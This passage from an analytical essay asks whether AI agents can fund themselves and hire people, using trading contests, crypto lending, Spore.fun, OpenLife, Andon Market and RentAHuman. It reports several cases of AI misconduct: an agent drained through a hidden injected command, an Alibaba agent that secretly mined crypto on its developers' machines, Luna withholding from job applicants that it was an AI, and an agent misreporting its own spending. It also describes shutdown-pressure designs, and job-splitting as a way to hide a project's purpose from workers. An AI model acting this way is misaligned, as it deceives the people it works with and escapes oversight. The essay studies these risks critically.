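The second premise of the argument is that a firm that has handed over its decisions can pay its bills from its own earnings. Trading, lending and online content are the usual candidates because software can do nearly everything they require. They use prices, account balances and web pages to produce ledger entries or files on a server, so nobody has to rent premises or post parcels. A trader or lender can also receive money within seconds and spend it on computing straight away, although advertising networks usually pay websites monthly.

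An agent can do all this with a crypto wallet, but Allen and colleagues think the industry still has to prove that crypto serves agents better than ordinary payment systems do. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several products that already let agents shop through existing payment networks and bank accounts.

Trading and lending need capital, while content needs an audience. Suppose an organisation must find $1,000 a month for computing and other costs. It needs $120,000 if it trades and makes 10% a year, or $240,000 if it lends its own money at 5%. A website that earns $5 per thousand page views needs almost no capital, but it needs 200,000 views a month. An agent with a few hundred dollars and no readers falls far short of all three requirements.

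### How an agent trades

A trading agent works in a loop. At set intervals, a program gathers recent prices, the agent's open positions, its remaining cash and perhaps some news, and sends them to a language model as text. The model replies with a decision in a fixed format, such as what to buy, how much, and at what price to exit a losing trade. Ordinary software checks the reply against limits, such as a maximum trade size, and sends the order to an exchange. The result is included in the text for the next round.

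Conventional trading programs react in well under a thousandth of a second, whereas a language model takes seconds to reply. An agent that runs on a language model can't compete on speed, so its advantage would have to come from understanding news or company reports better than other traders do.

### Contests with real money

Nof1, an American research lab, runs Alpha Arena, the best-known live test. The lab gives each of several leading models real money to trade without human intervention, and anyone can see the gains and losses, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Nof1 wanted to know whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training, as it explains in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

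In the first season, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, until 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four lost heavily, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending at $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro at $5,445, Grok at $4,208 and GPT-5 at $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The six models' combined holdings fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

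The models all worked from the same prompts but traded quite differently. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini sold short (bet that a price would fall) more often than the others, while Claude rarely did. Claude still lost 42%, so short selling can't be the whole explanation for the losses.

In a later two-week round using technology stocks such as Nvidia and Amazon, only Grok 4.2 made a profit, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). An earlier Grok had lost 58% in the crypto round, and neither of the two models that made money there did so again. This is roughly what we would expect if luck decided most of the results.

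A two-week trading contest is too short to tell luck from skill. ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests that these contests may be brief because the models mostly lose money, and notes that start-ups often use them to promote other products. Results also depend heavily on seemingly minor choices, such as how often the models run and which assets they may trade.

The usual way to test a strategy over a longer period is to run it on past prices. This works poorly for language models, because a model asked in 2026 how to trade in March 2020 has already read about the crash. Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to avoid this by removing everything that identified the companies from Chinese stock data covering the start of 2024 to 10 April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, against 36.9% for the main index, while Kimi lost 24.2%. Despite Qwen's result, Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, was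 not persuaded that AI improves stock picking. The spread between the models is a problem for anyone who wants to let an agent manage money unsupervised, since an owner in January 2024 would have had no obvious reason to prefer Qwen to Kimi.

### Why trading profits shrink

Newer models may well trade better than those in the first Alpha Arena, but other traders can buy them too. Suppose an agent notices that a share's price takes ten minutes to adjust to a certain kind of news. It buys at $100 and sells at $101. A second agent with the same model notices the same delay and has to buy earlier or pay more, perhaps $100.50. Once a hundred agents are watching for the news, the price jumps almost immediately, leaving nothing to earn.

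Meanwhile the agents keep paying fees. If the fee is 0.05% of each order's value, an agent whose daily orders add up to ten times its balance pays 0.5% of that balance a day, or nearly 7% in two weeks. It has to predict prices well enough to earn that back before it makes any profit.

Some profit must remain in the market, because nobody would pay to look for pricing mistakes if there were none to find. Most of it will probably go to firms with better data, lower fees or more capital. A large fund can spread the cost of a model over billions of dollars, whereas an agent with $10,000 and monthly costs of $1,000 would have to make 10% a month to break even. Trading could support some automated organisations, but it is a poor way for a small one to start.

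### Lending without staff

A smart-contract lender can run with very little judgement, because borrowers must pledge security worth more than their loan. Depositors put cryptocurrency into a common pool, and borrowers take some out, leaving a different cryptocurrency as security. A formula sets the interest rate, usually raising it as the pool empties, and the contract keeps a share of the interest. Nobody checks a borrower's job or credit history, since the contract can sell the security if its value falls too close to the amount owed.

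Suppose a borrower pledges 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, when one ether costs $3,000. The pledge is worth $30,000, and the borrower takes $20,000 in stablecoins. The contract allows the debt to reach 80% of the value of the pledge. The price at which the loan hits that limit is the debt divided by the number of ether times the threshold:

$20,000 / (10 × 0.8) = $2,500

If ether falls by about 17%, to below $2,500, the contract lets outsiders repay the debt and take the security at a small discount. With a 5% bonus, an outsider who repays the full $20,000 just below that price gets about $21,000 worth of ether. The borrower keeps the remaining 1.6 ether or so, along with the borrowed $20,000. Interest gradually raises the price at which outsiders can step in. At 6% a year, the debt would be $21,200 after twelve months, and that price would be $2,650.

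People accept these terms to get cash without selling ether they expect to rise, or to buy more of it. This limits the market to people who already own cryptocurrency. A baker who needs $20,000 for an oven probably doesn't have $30,000 in cryptocurrency, and lending to her without that collateral would require somebody to judge whether she will repay and to collect the money if she doesn't.

Of the three businesses, lending comes closest to paying for itself. A contract with $10 million on loan at 5% that keeps a tenth of the interest earns $50,000 a year, and its users pay the network fees for each transaction. But the $10 million belongs to depositors, who can usually withdraw it. The contract also relies on outside data feeds for the price of ether, and on people, typically token holders, to set the 80% threshold and adjust it when conditions change.

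Agents may also lend to one another without collateral. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put groups of six agents in simulated worlds where each needed energy to keep running and could earn it by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were only three puzzles a day. Across the twelve main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers of energy, and the researchers counted 18 loans, though nobody had told the agents to lend. In a separate world with no paid work, they talked and voted but transferred nothing. The loans kept some agents going, but all the new energy came from the puzzles. Lending can spread income among agents, but someone outside the group still has to provide it.

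### The forced sales of March 2020

One forced sale can cause another. When a contract sells one borrower's ether at just under $2,500, the sale may push the price down to $2,450 and make a second borrower's loan unsafe. The second forced sale lowers the price again. The whole market can collapse this way even if every contract works as its programmers intended.

Ether lost more than 40% of its value on 12 March 2020, as markets fell around the world at the start of the pandemic. Forced sales on exchanges, where traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices, helped drive it down. The fall made many loans at Maker, then the largest smart-contract lender, unsafe. Maker auctioned the ether pledged against them and relied on outside programs to bid for it, but the Ethereum network was so congested that many programs could not get their bids through. Some auctions were won with bids of zero. Bidders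 took more than $8 million of ether this way, and Maker ended up several million dollars short.

Maker's rules provided for the sale of new tokens to fill such a gap, but people still had to be willing to buy them. Token holders also voted within days to change how the auctions worked. Automated lending therefore survived partly because people with money had an interest in rescuing it. An organisation without such people would need reserves large enough to cover its worst day, and that amount would be hard to estimate from its income on ordinary days.

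### Websites that live on advertising

An automated website publishes articles written by a language model and gets its readers from search engines or social media. When someone opens a page, an advertising exchange auctions the ad space in a fraction of a second, and the site gets part of the winning bid. The site has to attract visits, but it doesn't have to persuade individual advertisers to pay it. It can also sell subscriptions if readers like the articles enough to pay for them.

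Qu and colleagues mention a developer, Luis Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. If each post cost more than that to write and publish, the agent lost money that week, although old posts can keep earning money. The example comes from Benavides' own LinkedIn post, and there is no sign that the agent repeated the result.

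The number of AI-written news sites suggests that some people find them worth publishing. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counts sites that publish mostly AI-written news with little human oversight and don't make this clear to readers. It found 49 in May 2023, 1,271 by May 2025 and more than 2,000 by October 2025. In 2023 it also found advertisements for 141 major brands on these sites, and Google's automated system had placed most of the advertisements. We can't tell from these figures how many of the sites make a profit or run without an owner. For most of them, someone probably chooses the subjects and collects the money.

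Everyone else can also produce articles cheaply. As the supply grows, each article gets fewer readers, and many people now ask a chatbot for the information instead of visiting a website. Faisal reports that Andon Labs required each of the 15 new businesses in its trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, to offer something a customer could not get by simply asking a chatbot. That rule would exclude most of the articles on an automated news site.

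Platforms can also cut off automated publishers or limit how much they post, so an agent may produce far more than it can distribute. X, formerly Twitter, limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from those that post through its developer tools. It has banned "inauthentic" accounts since April 2025.

### Publishing that moves prices and opinions

A publisher that also trades can profit from its articles without any advertising. It buys shares in a company, publishes good news about it and sells when the price rises. If the news is true and came from public sources, this may well be legal. If the news is false, this is fraud, but regulators can't act until they find the publisher. In Critch's story, one of the DAOs uses anonymous news sites in a similar way, to make companies more willing to deal with DAOs.

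Even a crude fake can move share prices. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes before officials denied the report. The main index fell only about 0.3%, but a trader who knew about the image beforehand could have made money from the dip.

AI-written articles also shifted opinion in an experiment that Josh Goldstein and colleagues published in 2024. Among Americans who had read no article, 24% agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda and 44% of those who read articles by GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is now very old, yet it wrote nearly as persuasively as the professionals. The study measured agreement straight after reading, though, and people who come across an obscure website may read less carefully than paid participants.

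### Three agents with wallets

Terminal of Truths, also called Truth Terminal, is the best-known case of an agent that made money from attention. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as a performance art project and let it post strange and provocative messages on X. The agent asked for funds, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It then promoted GOAT, a meme coin, meaning a token with no particular use whose price depends on how many people are excited about it.

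GOAT's total valuation reached $1 billion in December 2024, according to Hu and Rong's *Spore in the Wild* (2025). That figure is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the agent always had nowhere near $1 billion to spend. Hu and Rong write that the agent issued the token, while Marino and Juels write that the agent received a wallet with GOAT already in it, and that its promotion raised the value to over $1 million. If Marino and Juels are right, the agent showed that it could advertise an asset, but not that it could found a business.

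Agents can lose money quickly. One called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone about $100 in the cryptocurrency SOL but sent tokens worth about $450,000. Another, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 in ether after an attacker secretly gave it a command to send the money. Marino and Juels use these cases to argue that mistakes are more dangerous when an agent pays in cryptocurrency, because no bank can reverse the transfer.

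A spending limit outside the model's control might have prevented both losses. If the wallet had required a second approval for any payment above $500, Lobstar Wilde's mistake would have been harmless. An organisation with no people could have another agent give that approval. The second agent might catch a misplaced decimal point, but it could also fall for the same attack.

### How long the money lasts

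An organisation is self-funding when its income covers its costs. Until then, it spends its reserve. If the reserve is R, the monthly cost is c and the monthly income is r, with r below c, the organisation lasts R/(c − r) months. With a $6,000 reserve, monthly costs of $1,000 and monthly income of $700, it loses $300 a month and lasts 20 months. With no income, it would last six months.

Near break-even, small changes in income or costs greatly affect how long the organisation can keep running. If income rises to $900, the same reserve lasts 60 months. If costs fall by a third while income stays at $700, the organisation has a small surplus and can continue indefinitely. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or roughly $720 for a month of continuous use. Falling computing prices are probably the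 best reason to expect self-funding agents, since an agent could become viable without getting any better at its job. But its competitors' costs fall too, and they may cut their prices.

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can fund itself only if its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs over some period. They count five kinds of cost: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting servers, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The last is easy to overlook. If an agent finishes a $20 job only on its fourth try, and each try costs $6 in computing, it loses $4 on a job that would have made $14 if the first try had worked.

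An agent can also run out of money even when its expected revenue covers its costs. For example, an agent that earns $12,000 every December and spends $1,000 a month would break even over the year. But if it started in January with $6,000, it would have nothing left by the end of June.

Qu and colleagues answer the objection that no agent can reliably cover its costs by arguing that an agent need only be profitable in one narrow field, or only now and then. This is a reasonable reply if the agent can spend very little between profitable periods. An agent with $6,000 could last ten years if it cut its costs to $50 a month and stayed idle. It would outlive a more ambitious rival without running much of a business, so survival alone is weak evidence of commercial ability.

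Most early self-funding agents would probably still make money for their developers. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. The copies can keep all their earnings, share one wallet with the developer, or keep what they need and pay the developer a share of the surplus. The researchers expect the last two to appear first because developers profit from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can also stop the copies by withdrawing the money.

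### Automaton and the pressure to earn

Conway Research built the threat of running out of money into its Automaton template: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". The agent can rewrite its own code and, if it does well, create child agents with their own wallets. Three fixed laws require it to do no harm, earn money through honest work, and guard its reasoning against strangers.

COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* criticises this arrangement because an agent about to run out of money has a strong incentive to interpret "honest work" loosely, and nobody outside the system checks its interpretation. COAI Research thinks current versions are probably too weak to cause serious harm. The paper gives no figures for what any Automaton has earned, so the project is evidence that developers want to build self-funding agents, but not that they have succeeded.

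Agents might plausibly earn money dishonestly even without the threat of shutdown. Marino and Juels mention an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency on its developers' computers, though nobody had asked it to. Mining on someone else's machine needs no customers, and the owner pays for the electricity. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than legal work. If honest businesses keep losing money, an unusually large share of the agents that support themselves may be dishonest.

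*The Graveyard* by build or die lists 66 agents that have stopped, mostly because their deposit ran out. One of them, gpthustle, ran for 653 work cycles, and its last message expressed regret that it had only just added a subscription pop-up to its website. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so we can't calculate the failure rate from it.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, went further towards self-funding. Each of its agents issued a meme coin and used the proceeds to rent computing power. An agent whose coin reached a valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with small random changes to their settings. One that had not succeeded within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. The agents advertised constantly. Between January and April 2025, the original one wrote over 17,000 posts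 on X, all but 946 of them replies.

The system worked as planned at first. The second generation had two agents, Adam and Eve, followed by six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent survived, with $114,072 in its wallet. At an illustrative running cost of $1,000 a month, that would have lasted more than nine years with no further income.

Hu and Rong's account also shows how much the agents depended on people. Trading bots watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought the first tokens almost instantly, which left little for ordinary buyers and wiped out an entire generation. The developers wrote a defence that spread the launch over seven possible coins, but legitimate buyers complained. The next defence had the agent try several launches and announce the coin only when the early buying looked natural. Without these fixes, the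 experiment would probably have ended much sooner. The developers also kept a switch that could stop any agent.

The agents also didn't sell anything in the usual sense. People bought the coins hoping to resell them for more, and Adam and Eve's coins attracted money almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent had done much. Qu and colleagues similarly note that most agents of this type rely on a single source of income, usually a meme coin. That income can disappear if the fashion ends or if a platform bans the coins or the accounts that promote them.

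### The six agents with $600

A popular story seems to offer better evidence, but Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* took it from a thread on X and advises readers to be careful with the details. In its version, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, but the sixth, Sami, was still supporting itself five months later by looking for paid coding tasks and selling books.

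The original report, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), contradicts this. It ran six agents on several different models for about twelve weeks, starting from a balance of $600. No agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May 2026 the researchers gave them a "basic income" of $15 a day. Sami and the other five survived because they received this allowance.

The researchers also intervened by creating accounts for the agents, repairing faults and adding tools that the agents asked for. They removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. An early setting woke the agents every five minutes, and each waking cost a few cents, so most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep.

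Sami's first independent income came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a collection of its essays. To cover $15 a day, it would have to sell three copies daily, even before the payment platform's fee. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, on the agent's blog (samiopenlife), gives different figures, reporting one earlier job, a $50 bot for a client, and a budget of $30 a day. The spending total is exactly 79 times $30, so the agent seems to have multiplied its supposed budget instead of adding up its bills. By either account, it earned less than a dollar a day.

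The blog is more useful on what went wrong. One publishing platform banned the agent after about 30 days and another suspended it, both without giving a reason. Every bid the agent made on one marketplace for agents failed, and it found no work on a second. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that in August the agent was still writing and had three volumes on sale at $5 each.

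Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and the internet. The agents were much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work, as in the commercial trials. Most websites are built for a person who can receive a text message and pass a test designed to keep programs out. Better models might overcome the first problem without doing much about the second. In the meantime, a human owner can open the accounts in a few minutes, which gives an owned agent a large advantage over an ownerless one.

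### Customers, speculators and donors

The income in these cases comes from customers buying a product, speculators buying a token they hope to resell, and donors who like the project or want to see what happens. All three kinds of income can pay for computing equally well, but they are not equally good evidence that an automated organisation can run a business.

The difference is clear in AI Village, a public project in which agents with their own computers pursue goals while people watch. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first 30 days, when four agents raised about $2,000 for charity with help from people in the chat. Later, with the chat closed, agents made $200 selling their own merchandise, but according to AI Village, many of the buyers were viewers of the project. Someone who buys a T-shirt because an AI designed it is partly a donor. That income will probably disappear as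 AI shops become ordinary, and the stranger who bought sami's essays may also have been paying for the novelty.

Customers who simply want the product have been rarer. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made $698 in sales, according to a summary of Andon Labs' results. That is about $140 per business, and since the average loss was $203, each must have spent around $340 on average. Some customers bought funeral programmes, presumably because they needed them. dutchaiagency, a pair of agents that offers code reviews for $25 and shows its remaining funds on its website, reported no revenue.

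The kind of income also affects how hard it would be to close an organisation down. Donors, like sponsors, can stop giving. Speculators may keep an agent running for years, as the $114,072 in Spore.fun's wallet suggests, but hardly anyone except its coin holders would suffer if it disappeared. Customers may come to rely on what they buy, as they do in Critch's story. Speculation, which creates the least dependence of that kind, has so far been the largest source of money for ownerless agents.

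The second premise is more convincing for businesses that people have already built. An online shop with $30,000 in monthly sales and a decent profit margin can afford $1,000 a month for agents. If its owner then stops monitoring it, the shop could become a self-funding automated organisation without having had to survive on $600.

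## How an online organisation acts in the physical world through people

An online shop with $30,000 in monthly sales can replace its manager with software, but somebody still has to pack the parcels, let in the electrician and sign for the office. The argument's third premise is that an organisation with no body can pay human proxies, either individuals or whole firms, to do such things. What proxies supply largely determines how much they know about the organisation and what happens if they refuse.

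### What people can supply

The simplest thing for an online organisation to buy is labour for a single task, such as photographing a building or delivering a parcel. The worker knows the instructions and the price, but often doesn't know who wants the job done or whether the client is a person. A worker who refuses loses only the fee, and the refusal hardly affects the organisation because it can offer the job to the next applicant.

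An employee learns much more about the organisation than a courier does. A shop assistant will soon notice that the manager never appears, and will see what the business sells and who supplies it. Employees can ignore a foolish instruction, ask for better terms or leave, and replacing them takes longer than replacing a courier. But they may lose their income if they refuse, so many will put up with a boss they dislike.

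Some people supply a signature or a legal identity. They open a bank account, become a company's director or sign a lease, which gives the other party somebody to hold responsible. People did this for Skyfall's three businesses. A signatory may know everything about the organisation or, like someone who lends their name for a fee, almost nothing. Refusing to sign can stop a plan immediately if nobody else will sign. After signing, a person may find it expensive to back out because of the contract. A zero-member company would be one way to avoid needing an owner's signature.

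An organisation can also hire a whole firm, such as a builder or a haulier, and get managers, licences, insurance and staff through one contract. The firm's managers know what the client wants and whether it pays, but the carpenters may know only the client's name. The firm can turn the job down, demand money in advance or ask questions until it is satisfied. However, many firms already deal with clients by email, and a client that pays on time and writes clear instructions will seem better than average, even if it is fully automated.

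Public support is harder to buy but can protect everything else the organisation does. In Critch's story, the DAOs give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation. Human-run companies already mobilise their customers, who have a reason to defend a service they rely on even if nobody pays them to. In July 2015, when New York City was considering a cap on Uber's growth, Uber added a feature to its app that warned customers of long waits and invited them to email the mayor. The city shelved the plan that month and did not impose a cap until 2018. Uber also advertised and lobbied, so the emails may not have been decisive. The customers didn't need to know how Uber made its decisions, and any of them could ignore the request.

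### A gift shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, has used most of these kinds of help. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machines, opened it in April 2026 and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a payment card and an internet connection. Luna's task was to open a shop there and run it at a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and watches the shop through security cameras. It designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock, which includes books, candles and games.

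Luna hired contractors much as a human owner would. It found painters on the review site Yelp and wrote to them, according to the launch post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also commissioned a mural. It once picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with an alphabetical menu of locations.

Luna advertised for permanent staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed people by phone. It offered some applicants a job after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

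Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse people and put off good candidates. Moneywise reports that one of the people Luna hired had been wary of AI scams. An applicant who doesn't know that the manager is an AI can't turn the job down for that reason, and may find out only after leaving another job.

Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and Pirate Wires (2026) reports three hires by August. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has said that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

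Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while the attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, the agent reports making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asking "the Board" for help when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. One week's decisions included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to the staff schedule. These are the kinds of small decision that an owner would hand over first, though an agent's account of its own work deserves some caution, as Sami's spending total suggests.

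Petersson told USA Today that Luna had full autonomy apart from the lease, which the founders had to sign. But Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases. The shop is therefore not fully automated, and the people who signed its lease can close it.

### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the firing as an early sign of what working for an AI might be like. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also describes the AI as firing the employee.

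Luna's part in the dismissal was smaller than this suggests. Months earlier, it had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation. They also carried out the dismissal, because Luna thought the news should come in a conversation. According to an SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot, the employee had also left their post and charged snacks to the shop's card.

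Luna was more lenient than most human managers would have been, and Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The case is weak evidence that software can now run a workforce, because people spotted the problem, raised it and checked the answer. Their question also somewhat led Luna towards the recommendation it gave. They could still realistically have refused to follow it, and Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical.

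Another owner might not check so carefully. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) points out that simpler algorithms had already dismissed workers, including in delivery. In September, Andon Labs released a preview of Pion, a platform that lets people hand their businesses over to agents with access to email, phones and banking. A shop owner who uses such a system to save time has little reason to spend an hour reading an employee's file before approving each dismissal.

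### What the clerks could refuse

The clerks had a good deal of freedom. One told Pirate Wires that it was his easiest job ever and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it.

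The same clerk called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. InternetUA, relaying TIME's report, also quotes him as saying that he found the arrangement sickening but needed a job. He could safely ignore a bad instruction, but quitting would have meant losing income. The difficulty of quitting matters more than the freedom to ignore instructions if a worker objects to the business itself.

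Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also depends on staff who can disagree with its AI manager, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that this would probably make them explode. The staff could correct the mistake because they knew the kitchen and what the eggs were for.

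When two doctors visited Andon Market in June, its software, Luna, was offline, and the clerk could not accept their money because nobody had authorised him to. They spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. An organisation can reduce its workers' power by leaving decisions such as whether to accept payment to its software, but the workers then cannot help when the software fails.

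### The shop's losses

Andon Market has not made a profit. InternetUA reports a loss of almost $40,000 in five months. In September the SFGATE reporter found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If the store keeps losing about $8,000 a month, the remaining money will last about seven and a half months, but the lease runs for three years.

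The real loss may be larger. Over five months, rent of $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and two full-time clerks on San Francisco's minimum wage would add over $30,000. Unless sales were much better than visitors describe, Andon Labs probably paid some of these bills separately. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. The shop shows that an AI can recruit people and give them work if a company with money and a legal identity backs it, but not that an agent could pay them from its own earnings.

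### Hiring people through RentAHuman

Luna hired people through websites that human employers also use. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, aims to let AI agents hire people directly. An agent can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, or post a task with a price and a number of openings. People apply, the agent picks some of them, and those chosen send evidence that they have done the job. The site is supposed to hold the payment until then.

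Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Ninety-nine of the listings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a listing without anyone filling in a web page. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. But a person can also use these channels, and an agent can fill in a web page, so the figure does not show how many listings came from an AI acting alone.

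Workers were even less able to tell whether software had posted a listing. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

Many people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in their text but 29,953 in a table. The lower number is more likely to be right, because it matches the sum of the table's figures for the three posting channels.

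Their figures for work done also conflict. They write that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) had filled at least some places, but only 85 listings were marked as assigned, completed or partly filled. Their breakdown treats the 295 as individual places. The listings offered 12,049 places in all, which gives a fill rate of 2.4%, but the rate in the table is 0.8%. Either way, the site had filled very few places. Using 295 filled places and the lower count of applications, there were about a hundred applications for each filled place.

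People sometimes do the work for a listing even when its places are recorded as unfilled. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places on record, which suggests that this may have happened to other people too. People who have already done the job as part of the application gain little by refusing to work.

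### What the listings asked for in May

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set of listings, collected on 31 May and published in August. Removing advertisements and other irrelevant posts left 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters asked for physical action in 48.5% of these, photographs as proof in 37.1% and proof of identity in 30.9%. They had already cancelled 404 of the 779.

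A worker may have to prove their identity to a requester when nobody has verified the requester's name or whether it is a human or an agent. By May, 72 task listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 75% of those asked for physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings labelled human. Agents could plausibly be paying for things that software can't do, but a few projects could also account for the difference, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names and 30 of those listings were for research fieldwork.

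RentAHuman has advertised about 787,000 worker profiles, roughly a thousand for every task listing in the May sample. Creating a profile takes little effort, so the total reflects curiosity and the need for income more than the work available. Two rival sites had one listing between them in May. YeckehZaare counted requests rather than finished jobs, so neither study measures how much work people have done for agents.

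The large supply of willing people probably matters more for the third premise than the small amount of work agents have offered so far. An agent with money could find somebody for a $25 errand on RentAHuman, or on Yelp as Luna did. The lack of demand partly follows from the second premise, since agents that earn almost nothing can't pay many people.

Some requesters also wanted help with wrongdoing, including identity fraud and fake social-media engagement. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one wrongly. They wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so they would probably do worse on new ones, and posters could reword their listings to avoid them. Even so, basic screening would take little effort, and at the time the site appeared to have none.

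### How splitting a job hides its purpose

A worker can refuse to take part in something objectionable only if they know what it is. An organisation can keep workers from knowing by splitting a job into tasks that each look harmless and giving them to different people.

Suppose an organisation wants to buy every shop in a street before the owners realise they are all selling to the same buyer. It pays a student to photograph the shopfronts, a surveyor to estimate the rents and a caller to ask which owners might sell. Four law firms then handle the purchases for four companies. None of the people involved knows how the tasks fit together. The student may think the photographs are for a guidebook, and each law firm sees an ordinary sale.

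People hid their plans by acting through others long before AI agents existed. In the mid-1960s, Disney bought more than 27,000 acres in Florida through companies with unrelated names so that landowners would not raise their prices. It had most of the land by the time a newspaper identified it as the buyer in October 1965. Disney's plan was legal, and buying up the properties on a street usually is too. The same method could hide a much worse plan, because the workers wouldn't see its purpose either.

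Disney still needed executives and lawyers who knew the plan, and any of them could have revealed it. An AI agent could divide the work, write the instructions and collect the results without a human coordinator. One automated system on RentAHuman posted seven listings asking people to phone an organisation such as a public library, check a fact and send the answer to an address that software could read. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see only their own instructions, so a request to confirm opening hours looks innocent whatever the answer will be used for.

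Splitting a job also makes mistakes more likely. The staff in Stockholm knew that the café had no stove, but a courier hired only to deliver 120 eggs would not have known this and would have delivered them. For a complicated job, the organisation would have to check for everything an informed employee might have noticed, or accept more failures.

Platforms and banks may also see more than the workers do. On RentAHuman, one account used three display names, but the site's records still connected its posts. A bank may see payments to the student, the surveyor and all four law firms. An organisation can avoid this by spreading its work over several sites and banks, but it then needs more accounts and has to pass more identity checks. Splitting up the work therefore hides its purpose better from workers than from a platform or bank that looks for it, although the opening-hours example suggests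 that any single task may give them little reason to look.

### Permits, insurers and suppliers

Small errands are a poor guide to whether an organisation could carry out a project as large as those in Critch's story. To build a $20 million warehouse, for example, it would have to apply for planning permission, usually in a public process where neighbours can object. An engineer would have to approve the drawings and could lose their licence if the building were unsafe. An insurer would want to know who manages the site, and the steel supplier would probably want a deposit or a credit history.

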